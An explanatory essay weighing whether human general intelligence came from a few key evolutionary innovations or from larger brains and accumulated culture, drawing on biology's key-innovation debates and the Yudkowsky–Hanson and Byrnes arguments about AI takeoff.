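# Whether general intelligence in evolution arose from a few key innovations

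## Key innovations, adaptive radiations and the claim about general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to learn and solve problems across many unrelated domains, including new ones. Many animals do one difficult thing very well. Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can study both and design a dam with a honeycomb structure. This example comes from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Eliezer Yudkowsky, 2013), a paper on how fast artificial intelligence (AI) systems might improve themselves. How humans acquired general intelligence is a question for evolutionary biology, but some AI forecasters also use the answer as evidence.

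They argue from the difference between humans and chimpanzees. The two species share an ancestor that lived millions of years ago, which is recent by evolutionary standards, yet only humans have reached the Moon. They argue that a few changes in the design of the brain must have made the difference. If so, a few insights into the design of AI systems may be all that separates narrow programs from generally intelligent ones. A short version of the argument appears on the website *intelligence explosion*: the gap between the two species "illustrates how powerful it can be to rewrite an agent's cognitive algorithms".

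Yudkowsky puts the human brain at around four times the size of a chimpanzee's, but he thinks size explains little of the difference between them, because an organ's size can change quickly under strong selection. *Australopithecus*, an early relative of humans, had a brain not much larger than an ape's. If enlarging that brain fourfold were enough to produce a human, he argues, evolution would probably have needed much less than the roughly five million years it took. He concludes that most of the difference is "almost certainly algorithmic", meaning that it lies in how the brain processes information.

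The conclusion that the change was algorithmic leaves open how many changes there were. Arguing that there were few requires the further premise that the time was too short for many. That premise is in slight tension with the earlier one, that the time was too long for growth alone, though both could be true. But we can't infer the number of changes from the time available without knowing how fast selection redesigns a brain, which is part of the dispute. Hanson, an economist, and Yudkowsky had been debating the implications for AI since late 2008.

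Biologists are familiar with this kind of claim. A group of organisms flourishes, it has a striking trait that its relatives lack, and people credit the trait with the group's success. Biologists call such a trait a key innovation, and they have found over decades of research that it is hard to show that the trait caused the success.

### Darwin's finches and the counting of species

Darwin's finches, small birds of the Galápagos Islands, illustrate most of the vocabulary. One ancestral species gave rise to about 14. Different species eat seeds, fruit, insects on leaves or insects under bark, and their beaks differ in size and shape to match. A phylogeny is a tree showing how species are related and, if dated, when their lineages split. An ancestor and all its descendants form a clade. Two clades that are each other's closest relatives are sister clades, and they are equally old because they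 began at the same split. Speciation, the formation of a new species, adds branches to the tree, and extinction ends them. The diversification rate is the rate of speciation minus the rate of extinction.

If the diversification rate *r* is constant, one lineage grows on average to *N* = e^(*rt*) species after *t* million years. Darwin's finches reached 14 species in 2.3 million years, according to a 2001 estimate, so their *r* is about ln 14 ÷ 2.3, or a little over one per million years.

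The finches are also the textbook example of an adaptive radiation, in which one ancestral species gives rise to many that live in different ways. Losos (2010), in *Adaptive Radiation, Ecological Opportunity, and Evolutionary Determinism*, notes that mockingbirds have been in the Galápagos just as long and have hardly diversified, so an empty island is not enough to produce a radiation. Givnish (2015), in *Adaptive radiation versus 'radiation' and 'explosive diversification'*, points out that the finches gained species no faster than the tanagers of tropical America and the Caribbean from which they arose.

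Givnish's favourite case is more extreme. *Brocchinia*, a genus in the pineapple family, has evolved more ways of obtaining mineral nutrients than any other genus of flowering plants, yet it has only 20 species. Its sister clade, which contains all the other plants of the family, has about 3,200. Sister clades are the same age, so *t* cancels out when their average rates are compared. Despite its remarkable range of adaptations, *Brocchinia* has diversified more slowly than its sister clade, whose average rate is ln 3,200 ÷ ln 20, or about 2.7, times as high.

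A clade can also gain many species that live in similar ways. A group of 81 lupine species arose in the Andes within the last two to four million years, one of the fastest gains known in plants. Givnish doubts that this was mainly an adaptive radiation, because most of these lupines grow at or near ground level and live in much the same way. Their heavy seeds do not travel far, and valleys and ridges divide their habitat, so isolated populations diverge into separate species. Givnish argues for this explanation more than he tests it, but it seems hard to deny that a clade can have many species with little variety in their ways of life, or few species with a lot.

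### Two meanings of "key innovation"

The ornithologist Alden Miller introduced the idea in 1949, writing of the adjustments in body and physiology that were essential to the origin of major new groups. George Gaylord Simpson, a palaeontologist, built it into a wider theory in 1953. He thought in terms of adaptive zones, or, as *Origin of the cell nucleus, mitosis and sex* glosses the term, novel ways of life. A zone has to exist physically, and it also has to be empty or nearly so, otherwise the newcomers face established competitors. Losos lists four routes that Simpson described by which a lineage can find such an opening:

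- new resources appear, as when the spread of grasses gave the ancestors of horses something to exploit
- the species that used the resources die out, as at the end of the Cretaceous period
- the lineage colonises a place, often an island, where nobody uses them
- the lineage evolves a trait that lets it use resources it could not use before

Only the last of these is a key innovation, so even the classical theory did not treat traits as the only cause of success. It also held that a trait could do little without an opportunity to exploit.

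The meaning of "key innovation" shifted in the 1990s. In 1993, Craig Guyer and Joseph Slowinski proposed looking for traits found in lineages that form species more often or die out less often, and they described key innovations as traits believed to have increased diversification. Givnish deplores the change but concedes its appeal. A biologist can run a quantitative test with only a phylogeny and a list of which living species have the trait, without establishing what the trait does for the animal.

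Two definitions are therefore in use. A key innovation is either a new trait that opened new ways of life (the ecological definition) or a new trait that raised the rate at which a clade gains species (the diversification definition). Losos keeps the term for the ecological sense and wants another word for the other. Aryeh Miller, a biologist who works on lizards, also defines key innovations as novel features that facilitate major ecological shifts. In 2023, he, James Stroud and Losos published a review of the subject that is part of the same revival of the older, ecological meaning.

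The heat-sensing pits of boas and pythons show how much the two definitions can differ. Some of these snakes have rows of pits along their lips that detect infrared radiation from warm prey. In *In 'hot' pursuit*, Biswas, Ghosh and Agashe (2025) compiled data on 91 boa and python species, about 88% of those alive today, and mapped the pits onto a phylogeny. In their preferred reconstruction, the pits evolved at least five times and were lost once. Snakes with pits tend to live in trees (p ≈ 0.001) and eat warm-blooded prey (p < 0.001). They also compared models of which came first. For habitat, the model in which living in trees depends on having pits received 71% of the statistical support. The result for diet was less clear. A model in which pits and diet influence each other received 51%, and one in which diet depends on the pits received 47%.

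On that evidence, Biswas and colleagues call the pits a key innovation in the ecological sense. But they also note that early fossil snakes with pits seem to have lived mainly on the ground and eaten cold-blooded prey, so the pits may have become useful in the trees only long after they first appeared.

The evidence that the pits are a key innovation is much weaker under the diversification definition. Lineages with pits had an estimated diversification rate of about 0.14, and lineages without them ranged from 0.05 to 0.14, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The researchers compared 14 models of how the rates might vary. In the best one, rates differed across the tree for reasons unrelated to the pits, but a model in which the pits affected the rates fit almost as well. With only 91 species, the analysis could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, these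 results give no grounds for calling the pits a key innovation if the term is defined by species counts, even though the pits seem to have changed where these snakes live and what they eat.

Other groups show the same pattern as the snakes. Salamanders of the genus *Aneides* have modified feet that let them climb, unlike their ground-dwelling relatives, but Losos notes that the genus has produced only six species, all much alike. *Approaches to Macroevolution* adds flamingos and anteaters, which differ strikingly from their ancestors but include few species. Wainwright and Price (2016), in *The Impact of Organismal Innovation on Functional and Ecological Diversification*, examined five feeding innovations in wrasses and parrotfishes, including a split lower lip that helps cleaner fish pick parasites off other fish. All five changed what the fish ate, but most did not lead to great variety.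 Some of the groups were so small that an effect could have gone undetected, as with the snakes.

*Key innovations and the diversification of Hymenoptera*, a study of wasps, bees and ants, defends the diversification definition as a workable first step, since a trait associated with a higher diversification rate merits a closer look. It is more cautious about negative results, because a clade may acquire a trait long before it begins to diversify.

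Whether human intelligence counts as a key innovation depends on the definition. The human lineage has one living species, while its sister clade has two, the chimpanzee and the bonobo, so general intelligence does not qualify by a count of living species. Anyone who borrows the term for the argument about AI must therefore mean the ecological sense. General intelligence easily fits that sense, since humans live in nearly every habitat on land by means that no other ape has.

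Even so, the ecological sense of "key innovation" is not enough to support the forecasters' claim, because it describes what a trait made possible without specifying how many steps the trait took to evolve. Bird flight is a standard example, yet it required wings, an enlarged cerebellum and a larger, bony breastbone, which arose separately, millions of years apart. *Diversification in evolutionary arenas* uses the word "confluence" for several traits, environmental changes and movements to new places that come together one after another. It can also be hard to tell which step mattered. According to research described by Stroud, Day and colleagues (2025) in *A global perspective on adaptive radiation*, early land vertebrates radiated extensively only after some of them had begun to eat plants, even though the move onto land looks like the decisive event.

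Biologists can sometimes resolve such cases when a trait has evolved several times, as pits did in boas and pythons. Biswas and colleagues say that a similar analysis would be difficult for pit vipers, whose pits evolved only once. Human-level intelligence presents the same difficulty because it also evolved only once.

### Architecture, scale and stored knowledge

If humans owe their success to their minds, those minds must differ in some way from the minds of other apes. There are three main candidates for this difference.

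An architectural insight is a change in how a mind or learning system is organised, as opposed to its size, training data or stored knowledge. Natural selection can also make this kind of change, such as new wiring or a new rule for learning, though it does so without insight. Scale is the amount of neural tissue with the design held fixed or, in a machine, the amount of computation, data and parameters (the numbers a network adjusts during training). Stored knowledge is what a mind has learned, including from others. Humans have a great deal of it because of cumulative culture, in which people pass on knowledge and improve it over generations beyond what one individual could discover.

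Rival accounts of human evolution differ mainly over how much credit they give to brain architecture, communication and population size. Yudkowsky gives most of it to architecture, but he acknowledges that the Moon landing is a poor measure of what a single brain can do, because humans far outnumber chimpanzees and communicate much better. Any part of the achievement that is due to writing or population size cannot also be credited to better brains. But he argues that even if chimpanzees could transfer skills directly from brain to brain, they would probably not understand linear algebra in a million years. Culture on the human scale requires a certain kind of mind, so the contributions of brains and culture cannot simply be added together.

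The effects of architecture and scale are also hard to separate. The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, so if a mutation let a brain do the same work with less tissue, and extra thinking brought little benefit, selection would favour a smaller brain. Over human evolution brains grew instead, and Yudkowsky infers that better algorithms had made each additional bit of brain more worth having, much as cheaper lighting can lead people to spend more on lighting in total. He admits that this reveals almost nothing about how much a larger brain with unchanged algorithms would achieve. The growth of fossil skulls also cannot settle the matter alone, because larger brains could be the cause of greater intelligence or, as Yudkowsky thinks, a consequence of better algorithms.

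The three candidates lead to different expectations for AI. If scale made the difference between apes and humans, generally intelligent machines might come mostly from spending more on computation and data. If stored knowledge did, much would depend on what machines can learn from what humans have recorded and from one another. If a few changes in architecture did, a small number of discoveries could produce a sudden jump, and projections from the growth of computing power would not predict it. Yudkowsky called such projections "entirely pointless".

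How much the history of apes should count in forecasts about machines depends on three questions:

1. Can anyone show that a single trait caused a lineage to succeed? If biologists struggle to do so with hundreds of species and many independent origins, confidence about one species needs some special justification.
2. Does the human lineage show a sudden change in design? Fossil skulls, genes and stone tools bear on this, though none of them records an algorithm.
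3. Has progress in AI come from a few insights, or mostly from scale and data? The history of AI research can answer this directly, whatever happened to the apes.

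## The view that a few decisive changes produced general intelligence

To Yudkowsky, human brains look like scaled-up chimpanzee brains with a larger prefrontal cortex, a region behind the forehead that is important for planning, and "any number of neural tweaks". Both species inherited most of their neural architecture from their common ancestor. He compares chimpanzee intelligence to a cake and human intelligence to the icing. If he is right, a small addition to the biology enormously increased what the animal could do.

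He does not think this addition lets humans think about everything. People can grasp ideas that chimpanzees cannot represent, such as the number thirty-seven, but many people have tried and failed to understand linear algebra. He therefore prefers to say that humans have "significantly more generally applicable intelligence" than chimpanzees.

He also argues that brains did not become harder to improve as they got better. *Homo erectus* appeared a little under two million years ago, and the evolution from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the evolution from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Charts of brain size over time look straight or bend slightly upwards, though he admits that selection for intelligence probably grew stronger, which could explain the upward bend by itself. His other evidence is that only one species dominates. If each advance had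 been much harder than the one before, chimpanzees should have had time to reach some of the earlier stages, such as a simple protolanguage, while humans were still evolving full grammar.

Humans once had close competitors, which weakens the point about one dominant species. Neanderthals, whose brains may have been larger than ours, died out only about 40,000 years ago. But they shared most of their evolutionary history with us, so their existence does not show that an independent lineage could have caught up.

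### How many changes there was time for

Yudkowsky gives two formulas from population genetics for roughly quantifying the changes. If a mutation raises its bearer's fitness by a fraction *s*, it has a probability of about 2*s* of spreading through the whole population. If it spreads, it takes about 2 ln(*N*)/*s* generations, where *N* is the population size. For a 3% advantage (*s* = 0.03) in a population of 500,000, the probability is about 6% and the time is about 875 generations.

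He estimates that humans and chimpanzees separated a few hundred thousand generations ago. If they separated 250,000 generations ago, about 285 such mutations could have spread one after another. If each mutation gave an advantage of just 1%, only about 95 could have.

These figures are for mutations that spread one after another, as they must when each is useful only once the previous one is common. Independent mutations can spread at the same time, so the total could be much larger. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out the wait for each useful mutation to appear. It is crude, but it suggests that there was time for many dependent steps. Yudkowsky uses the limit on sequential steps to explain why humans did not evolve a mostly new brain. That limit does not imply that the changes were few, and he does not commit to a number in his 2013 paper.

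### Why the size of single insights matters

In 2011, at an event hosted by the trading firm Jane Street Capital, Hanson and Yudkowsky debated how large an advantage the first to achieve an intelligence explosion would gain. In such an explosion, AI systems rapidly improve AI systems. Yudkowsky argued that the first to achieve one would quickly control a larger share of their world than the first farmers or industrialists did of theirs. The audience favoured Yudkowsky by 45 votes to 40 before the debate and Hanson by 33 to 32 afterwards.

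Hanson summarised his position in a blog post, *Debating Yudkowsky*. The key issue for him was how "chunky and powerful" the undiscovered insights into the architecture of thinking are. Suppose one team finds a powerful insight and builds an AI around it. If that AI is better at finding further insights than all the other teams together, it can find another, restructure itself and repeat the process. After a few weeks it might know more than the rest of the world. Fast chips and editable code would not create such a lead, because every team has them.

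If progress consists of many small insights, no team is likely to get far ahead. In a 2008 post reprinted in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013), Hanson calls a design "lumpy" when its quality depends on a few crucial choices. Lumpy designs make competitors' results vary more.

A simple model shows by how much. Suppose there are *n* equally valuable insights, each team has an even chance of finding each one, and a design's quality is the share of them it contains. The standard deviation of quality, which measures how widely teams spread around the average, is then 0.5/√*n*. With one insight it is 0.5, because each team finds either everything or nothing. With 100 insights it is 0.05, and with 10,000 it is 0.005, so all the teams find very nearly half the insights.

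A large insight gives a lasting lead only if rivals cannot copy it. Yudkowsky points out that the mutations that improved human brains did not spread to chimpanzees, so chimpanzees fell further behind, whereas a poor country can import what a rich one has learned. He expects a single AI project to pull ahead, mainly because he expects very large returns once an AI can improve itself. But he acknowledges that open-source chess programs progressed faster because their developers shared improvements, and this moved him some way towards Hanson's view. The comparison with apes therefore depends on large insights and on either secrecy or designs too different to share.

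### Six reasons and Hanson's answers

According to Hanson, Yudkowsky gave six reasons in the debate for thinking that powerful architectural insights remain undiscovered. Hanson answered each of them:

1. People who do well on one kind of mental task tend to do well on others, as if a common factor lay behind them all. Hanson replies that the correlation could arise because able people have children together, because abilities support each other, or because brains differ in some chemical resource. He sees little reason to think that people with high IQs have an architectural feature that others lack.
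2. Humans make many specific errors in reasoning, which suggests that a better design is possible. Hanson replies that every mind trades accuracy against speed and cost, and that these errors may do little harm in ordinary decisions. Cheaper computation would make minds more reliable without a new architecture.
3. Humans have completely dominated chimpanzees. Hanson credits the accumulation of knowledge through culture, which brings large benefits only past a certain threshold.
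4. Chimpanzees cannot work as scientists in human society. Hanson replies that people with low IQs cannot either, though nobody thinks they lack a special architecture. Chimpanzees also fail at simple jobs for which they seem intelligent enough, and he puts this down to the fact that most animals refuse to take orders.
5. People invented science, which brought progress in many fields at once. Hanson replies that science needed enough people and enough communication between them. It required no change in the brain, and earlier attempts probably failed because they were too small.
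6. Researchers who aim at artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broad abilities like those of humans, concentrate on architecture and share little content. Hanson replies that they are a small community, and that most AI researchers spend their time collecting and implementing small insights.

Some of these reasons show at most that minds could be better than ours, which is little evidence about the size of the steps. For example, an AI might avoid human errors because of many small corrections.

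Differences between people are also poor evidence for architectural insights. Yudkowsky points out that the mathematician John von Neumann achieved far more than most scientists without a brain twice the normal size, so something other than size must explain the difference. But Yudkowsky also argues that in a species that reproduces sexually, nearly everyone must have the same complex machinery, and individuals differ mainly in small variations that work independently. If so, von Neumann had the same basic architecture as everybody else.

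The comparison with chimpanzees is harder to dismiss. No chimpanzee has learned long division, and a refusal to take orders hardly explains that, though it might explain why chimpanzees make poor workers. Hanson's cultural explanation is the stronger alternative.

### Byrnes and a simple core in the cortex

Steven Byrnes, who approaches AI safety through neuroscience, revived much of this view in *Foom & Doom 1* (2025). "Foom" is slang for a very rapid rise in an AI's abilities. Byrnes argues that there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, lack. He places it in the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer.

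The cortex consists of roughly 100 million repeating units, each with about six layers of cells. Byrnes regards it as a more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns from experience. One region comes to handle vision and another language, but he thinks they learn in basically the same way. People later used the same brain design to invent farming, science and rockets, which had little to do with life on the African savannah. Researchers have proposed dozens of conflicting theories of what the layers do, and the simulations based on them are toys, so Byrnes concludes that an extremely powerful learning algorithm has yet to be discovered.

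He thinks LLMs make up for its absence with vast amounts of computation and engineering. In his view, their abilities come almost entirely from imitating human text, whereas people can create things they have never encountered. He gives the example of children in Nicaragua who had not been exposed to a grammatical language and created one, Nicaraguan Sign Language.

His predictions are unusually specific:

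- LLMs will never reach superintelligence, meaning the ability to work things out much better and faster than humans in essentially every field.
- The new kind of AI will probably arrive 5 to 25 years after 2025.
- Training it to human level will take about a thousandth of the computation that went into GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, and something like one gaming graphics card could run it.
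- Once it does anything impressive that existing AI cannot do, it will need only 0 to 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent. This will take two years at most.

Yudkowsky emphasises AI systems that improve themselves as the driver of the sharp rise. Byrnes expects the rise even without self-improvement, because he thinks anyone who understood the brain's algorithm could quickly build something far beyond human ability.

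Readers challenged nearly every step. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, argued that developers would first have a crude, inefficient version of the new algorithm. They would run it on huge computer clusters and combine it with LLMs, so progress would be more gradual. He also argued that a simple core can still take a long time to develop. A 30-page guide could explain the core of a modern LLM, he wrote, but developing it took many years of research.

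Byrnes replied that crude versions would attract little notice because LLMs would already do the same things better. By the time the new AI could do something that LLMs could not, most of the work would be done. His answer is consistent, but it makes the prediction less informative. As LLMs improve, the new AI has to do more to count as impressive, so the remaining distance to superintelligence shrinks however the cortex works.

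Another commenter doubted that a mind would fit on a gaming graphics card. The brain has roughly 100 trillion synapses, the connections between its neurons. At one byte per synapse, they would fill 100 terabytes, about 3,000 times the 32 gigabytes of memory on a high-end card. Storing just one number for every hundred synapses, at a quarter of a byte each, would still take 250 gigabytes. The objection assumes that a machine would need at least that many stored numbers, and nobody knows whether it would.

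Others questioned whether the cortex has anything that LLMs lack. One thought that both build a predictive model of the world, and that what LLMs lack lies in older structures beneath the cortex. Another cited the neuroscientist Beren Millidge, who wrote that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". Elsewhere in the discussion, Byrnes said that AI researchers already know about the brain's other useful components, such as its ways of learning from rewards, and that the cortex is the one they have yet to figure out.

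Nobody can settle this by comparing the two algorithms, because one of them is unknown. Byrnes's evidence that LLMs lack the core is mainly what they can't do, such as found a company and grow it to a billion dollars in annual revenue without human help. This evidence can change with each new model.

He also considers the objection that somebody would already have found such a valuable algorithm. He concedes that sudden breakthroughs in potentially lucrative technologies are rare, but replies that simple ideas, such as putting wheels on suitcases, can take a long time to find. This is a fair reply, though it shows only that a simple core could have escaped notice.

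### The argument from the genome

Byrnes also argues, for readers who doubt his account of the cortex, that whatever algorithm the brain uses must be simple enough to fit in the genome, which is rather small.

The human genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each is one of four possibilities, so it carries at most two bits of information, for a total of about 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. Recording one bit about each of 100 trillion synapses would take about 16,000 times as much. The genome is therefore too small to list the brain's connections one by one, and has to contain something more like rules for growing a brain and changing its connections with experience.

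One commenter objected that part of the design might lie outside the genes, in the machinery of the cell or the womb. Byrnes answered that the genome specifies that machinery too. This seems mostly right, and it is hard to avoid concluding that much of an adult mind comes from learning. But a 775-megabyte genome could hold a long list of separate mechanisms as easily as one elegant principle. Byrnes says that the size of the genome is not his strongest argument, and he puts more weight on the uniformity of the cortex.

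A compact algorithm also need not have evolved in a single step. Another commenter pointed out that evolution works by local search, so each innovation that makes up the brain's algorithm should have been useful when it appeared. The commenter suggested, purely for illustration, that there might be twenty such innovations, and granted that one of them could still account for most of the benefit.

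Another commenter observed that the modern steam engine developed step by step from cruder engines, but someone copying the finished design piece by piece may get nothing useful until the last piece is in place. AI developers who copy the brain in this way could therefore see sudden improvement even if brains improved gradually.

A compact algorithm also need not be recent. All mammals have a cortex, and the same commenter suggested that rat brains might already contain all the fundamental insights. Much of later evolution may then have gone into supporting larger brains, for example by growing blood vessels to supply them with oxygen, whereas an AI researcher who had found the algorithm could "just change one number" to make the system bigger.

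If the core is as old as the first mammals, Byrnes could still be right that AI needs only one or a few architectural insights. But the core would not explain why humans differ from chimpanzees, since chimpanzees would have it too. That difference would have to come from something else, such as scale, culture or many smaller changes. Byrnes stresses that little evolution separates humans from chimpanzees, which fits an old core at least as well as a new one.

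### Single changes proposed in the human sciences

Some linguists, archaeologists and neuroscientists have made more definite claims about the human lineage. In *Why Only Us* (2016), the computer scientist Robert Berwick and the linguist Noam Chomsky trace language to one mental operation, Merge, which combines two items into a set. It can combine "the" and "book", then combine the result with "read" to give {read, {the, book}}. Because Merge can apply to its own results, a finite vocabulary yields an unlimited number of structured expressions.

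Berwick and Chomsky think that a mutation in one individual could have produced Merge by slightly rewiring the brain. They think there was no halfway stage, because an operation either applies to its own results or does not. They place the change between about 200,000 years ago, when anatomically modern humans had appeared, and about 60,000 years ago, when people were spreading out of Africa. In their account, Merge first helped the people who had it to think and plan, and speech came later.

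Linguists define the operation in a way that allows no halfway stage, but the neural machinery that carries it out, and the memory needed to use it on long sentences, could have evolved in many steps.

In *The Dawn of Human Culture* (2002), written with Blake Edgar, the archaeologist Richard Klein uses artefacts to argue that people began to behave in fully modern ways long after they looked modern. Art, ornaments and more varied tools became common only around 50,000 years ago. Klein attributes this to a mutation that reorganised the brain and perhaps made modern language possible. Brains had already reached their present size, so he would not expect the change to show in fossil skulls, which makes the mutation difficult to confirm or rule out.

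The neurophysiologist William Calvin proposed a different kind of decisive change in *The Emergence of Intelligence* (1994). Signals from the arm arrive too late to correct a throw, so the brain has to prepare the whole sequence of muscle commands in advance. Calvin suggested that the same machinery could also arrange words into sentences and actions into plans. Selection for accurate throwing or hammering would then have improved language and foresight as a by-product. On his account, general intelligence could arise from one specialised facility that had many uses, without a mutation specifically for it.

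These three accounts propose different changes, which need not have happened at the same time. If a single change was decisive, at most one account can have identified it, but someone who believes in a few decisive changes could accept more than one account. All three differ from Byrnes's account, which does not require anything new in the human lineage.

### What to expect if the view is right

Versions of this view imply different dates for the decisive change. Klein's mutation should be about 50,000 years old, and if it explains why modern humans replaced Neanderthals, Neanderthals should have lacked it. Merge could be somewhat older. Calvin's facility could have begun to evolve much earlier, when accurate throwing first became useful. Byrnes's core might be present in every mammal. If so, evidence about human origins would hardly test his view, and the main test would be his predictions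 about AI.

This view is correct only if a small number of changes account for most of the gap in intelligence between humans and other apes. Finding a difference between them is also not enough to show this, because two lineages that have been separate for millions of years will differ in many ways, and any one of those differences can look decisive in hindsight.

| Evidence | What to expect if a few changes in design were decisive | What would count against it |
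|---|---|---|
| Brains | A difference in organisation between humans and other apes that brain size does not predict | Human brains that closely match what one would predict for a primate brain of their size |
| Genes | A few variants with large effects on the brain, which nearly all living people have and other apes lack | Very many variants with small effects, which arose over a long period |
| Artefacts | A long period of little change, then a rapid and lasting increase in variety that population growth does not explain | A gradual build-up, or techniques that appear, vanish and reappear in different places |
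| AI | Sudden gains from a new architecture that larger versions of older systems cannot match, and a long lead for whoever finds it first | Steady gains from more computation, more data and many small improvements, with rivals close behind |

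## The view that larger brains and accumulated culture were enough

On the rival view, the human brain has much the same design as other primates' brains but contains more neurons, and people learn what earlier generations discovered. Some supporters attribute human intelligence mostly to brain size and others mostly to culture, and many think that each made the other more beneficial.

### Counting neurons

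The case for size owes most to the neuroscientist Suzana Herculano-Houzel, who developed a new way of counting brain cells with her colleague Roberto Lent. Cells are packed far more densely in some parts of a brain than in others, so estimates from a few tissue samples under a microscope can be wrong. Their method, the isotropic fractionator, avoids this problem by turning the tissue into a liquid. As *All brains are made of this* describes, researchers grind up preserved tissue in detergent, which breaks open the cells but leaves their nuclei whole. They shake the liquid until the nuclei spread evenly, count the nuclei in a few tiny samples and use those counts to calculate the total. An antibody that sticks to a protein in the nuclei of neurons shows what share of the cells are neurons. If 200 millilitres of liquid hold a million nuclei per millilitre, and 20% of them carry the marker,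 the tissue contained 40 million neurons.

Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, a study that Herculano-Houzel co-wrote, list counts for the cerebral cortex next to the numbers that brain mass predicts:

| Species | Brain mass (g) | Cortical neurons, counted (billions) | Cortical neurons, predicted (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
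| Human | 1,460 | 16.3 | 24.5 |
| Chimpanzee | 449 | 6–7 | 8.2 |
| Baboon | 152 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Rhesus monkey | 93 | 1.7 | 1.9 |
| African elephant | 4,420 | 5.6 | 5.5 |
| Minke whale | 2,684 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| Giraffe | 700 | 1.7 | 1.3 |

Each prediction comes from a formula for the animal's own group. Among primates, the number of cortical neurons rises with brain mass to the power 0.933, so a brain ten times heavier has about 8.6 times as many. In the group that includes giraffes and whales, the power is 0.6, and a brain ten times heavier has only about four times as many cortical neurons because they are less densely packed.

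The human cortex has about two and a half times as many neurons as a chimpanzee's, but about a third fewer than the primate formula predicts. *Brain scaling in mammalian evolution* reports that the ratio of neurons in the human cortex to neurons in the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum, is not the highest among primates. In this sense, humans have a scaled-up primate brain.

The human figures are imprecise. Goriely (2024) notes in *Eighty-six billion and counting* that the standard total of 86 billion neurons for the whole brain comes from the brains of four men. He calculates that the true average for men could be from 73 to 99 billion. A second study, of five elderly women, found an average of 67 billion. For the cortex alone, *The uniqueness of the human brain* lists three studies with averages of 10.2, 16.5 and 21 billion. Even the lowest exceeds the 8 or 9 billion that Avelino-de-Souza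 and colleagues give for gorillas and orangutans.

Counting nuclei also does not show how neurons connect. The counts remove one reason to expect a new design in the human brain, but such a design would not show up in them.

### Elephants and whales

Elephants and whales have much larger brains than humans, which is a problem for the view that size made the difference. Herculano-Houzel answers that most of their neurons are outside the cortex. *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014) reports 257 billion neurons in an African elephant's brain, three times the human total, but 97.5% of them were in the cerebellum, a structure at the back of the brain that helps to control movement. The elephant's cortex has slightly fewer neurons than a chimpanzee's.

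The whale counts are in dispute. Mortensen, Pakkenberg and colleagues (2014), in *Quantitative relationships in delphinid neocortex*, estimated that long-finned pilot whales have 37.2 billion cortical neurons, almost twice as many as humans. They used stereology, which involves counting the cells inside small frames placed at random on thin slices of brain, then multiplying the density by the volume. They concluded that the number of neurons cannot explain why humans are cleverer than whales. An earlier stereological study of minke whales found 12.8 billion, four times the count in the table.

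Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues attribute the gap to sparse sampling, since the earlier minke study counted at most 215 neurons per brain. This explanation seems incomplete, because a random sample of 200 neurons should give an error of around 7%, equally likely in either direction. A fourfold gap suggests that one of the methods is biased. Perhaps the counting frames fell in unusually crowded places, or the antibody misses some whale neurons. The low count fits the pattern of the whale's relatives on land, but it comes from half the brain of one whale.

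If the low counts are right, no elephant or whale comes close to humans in cortical neurons. If the high counts are right, supporters of this view need another reason why whales have no technology. They could point out that whales have no hands and cannot light fires. Even the low counts give some support to the opposing view, because dense packing of neurons is a feature of how primate brains are built. But monkey brains are densely packed too, so dense packing cannot be what separates humans from chimpanzees.

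### What more capacity could do

Cantlon and Piantadosi (2024) argue in *Uniquely human intelligence arose from expanded information capacity* that a change in quantity can produce a change in kind, so more of the same brain could lead to grammar or algebra. They use "capacity" to mean the amount of information that a mind can store and pass between its parts in a given time. They reject "silver-bullet" theories, which explain human uniqueness by one special skill, such as grammar or reasoning about other minds.

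Cantlon and Piantadosi's clearest example is the sequence ABAB. Someone who can hold only three items in mind sees ABA and cannot notice that AB repeats. They used a computer model to look for the shortest program that would produce each possible sequence. Short sequences generally had no program shorter than the sequence itself, so even an ideal learner could only memorise them. Once the model could hold more than four or five items, it began to find rules. Analogies also need four items, as in "dog is to wolf as cat is to cougar". A modest increase in memory could therefore make a whole class of ideas possible.

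If larger brains and accumulated culture were enough, other animals should have some success at supposedly human skills, and humans should do better even at simple tasks. Both seem to be true. In one experiment, animals had to find food under the odd one out of three objects. Chimpanzees needed 2,208 trials to reach 90% accuracy and monkeys needed 3,508, while children aged three to five needed about 200. In another project, a young bonobo and a child learned to communicate with the same keyboard of symbols. The bonobo understood word order and could tell "put some water in the coke" from "put some coke in the water", but it struggled with requests to fetch two things at once.

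This is good evidence that humans differ from apes in some general way, but weaker evidence that the difference is in capacity. A better learning algorithm would also speed up learning on every task, and the children had grown up with language and teaching. Cantlon and Piantadosi acknowledge that capacity is difficult to measure directly.

Another difficulty is that the increase in neurons seems too small. In artificial neural networks, errors tend to fall slowly as the network grows. Suppose that a brain's errors fell in proportion to the number of neurons to the power −0.1, an exponent chosen only for illustration. Two and a half times as many neurons would then reduce errors by about 9%. *Scaling laws vs individual differences*, a blog post that compares brains with artificial networks, considers the related puzzle of why people differ greatly in ability although their brains differ little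 in size. It suggests that near the human level a small reduction in error might make many more tasks solvable. The four-item threshold would be an example. Without an effect like this, extra neurons seem too small a change to account for the Moon landing by themselves.

### Henrich's loop

According to Harvard Magazine's *What Makes Humans Smart?* (2023), the Harvard anthropologist Joseph Henrich argues that human brilliance "emerges from the sharing of information in communities and networks across ..." rather than from any one person's brain.

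His book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) describes what happens to clever people who lack local know-how. In 1861 the explorers Burke and Wills ran out of food at Cooper Creek in Australia, where the Yandruwandha people lived well. The explorers copied them in eating nardoo, a fern that is harmful unless prepared correctly. Although their brains had the same design as those of the Yandruwandha, the explorers left out some of the preparation steps and died.

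Henrich explains the growth of the brain as a feedback loop with culture. The more know-how a group has, the more a child gains from a brain that can learn it, so selection favours larger brains. Larger brains can hold and improve more know-how, which further increases the advantage of a larger brain. The loop is hard to start, because a large brain is not worth having when there is little to learn, and little know-how accumulates while brains are small.

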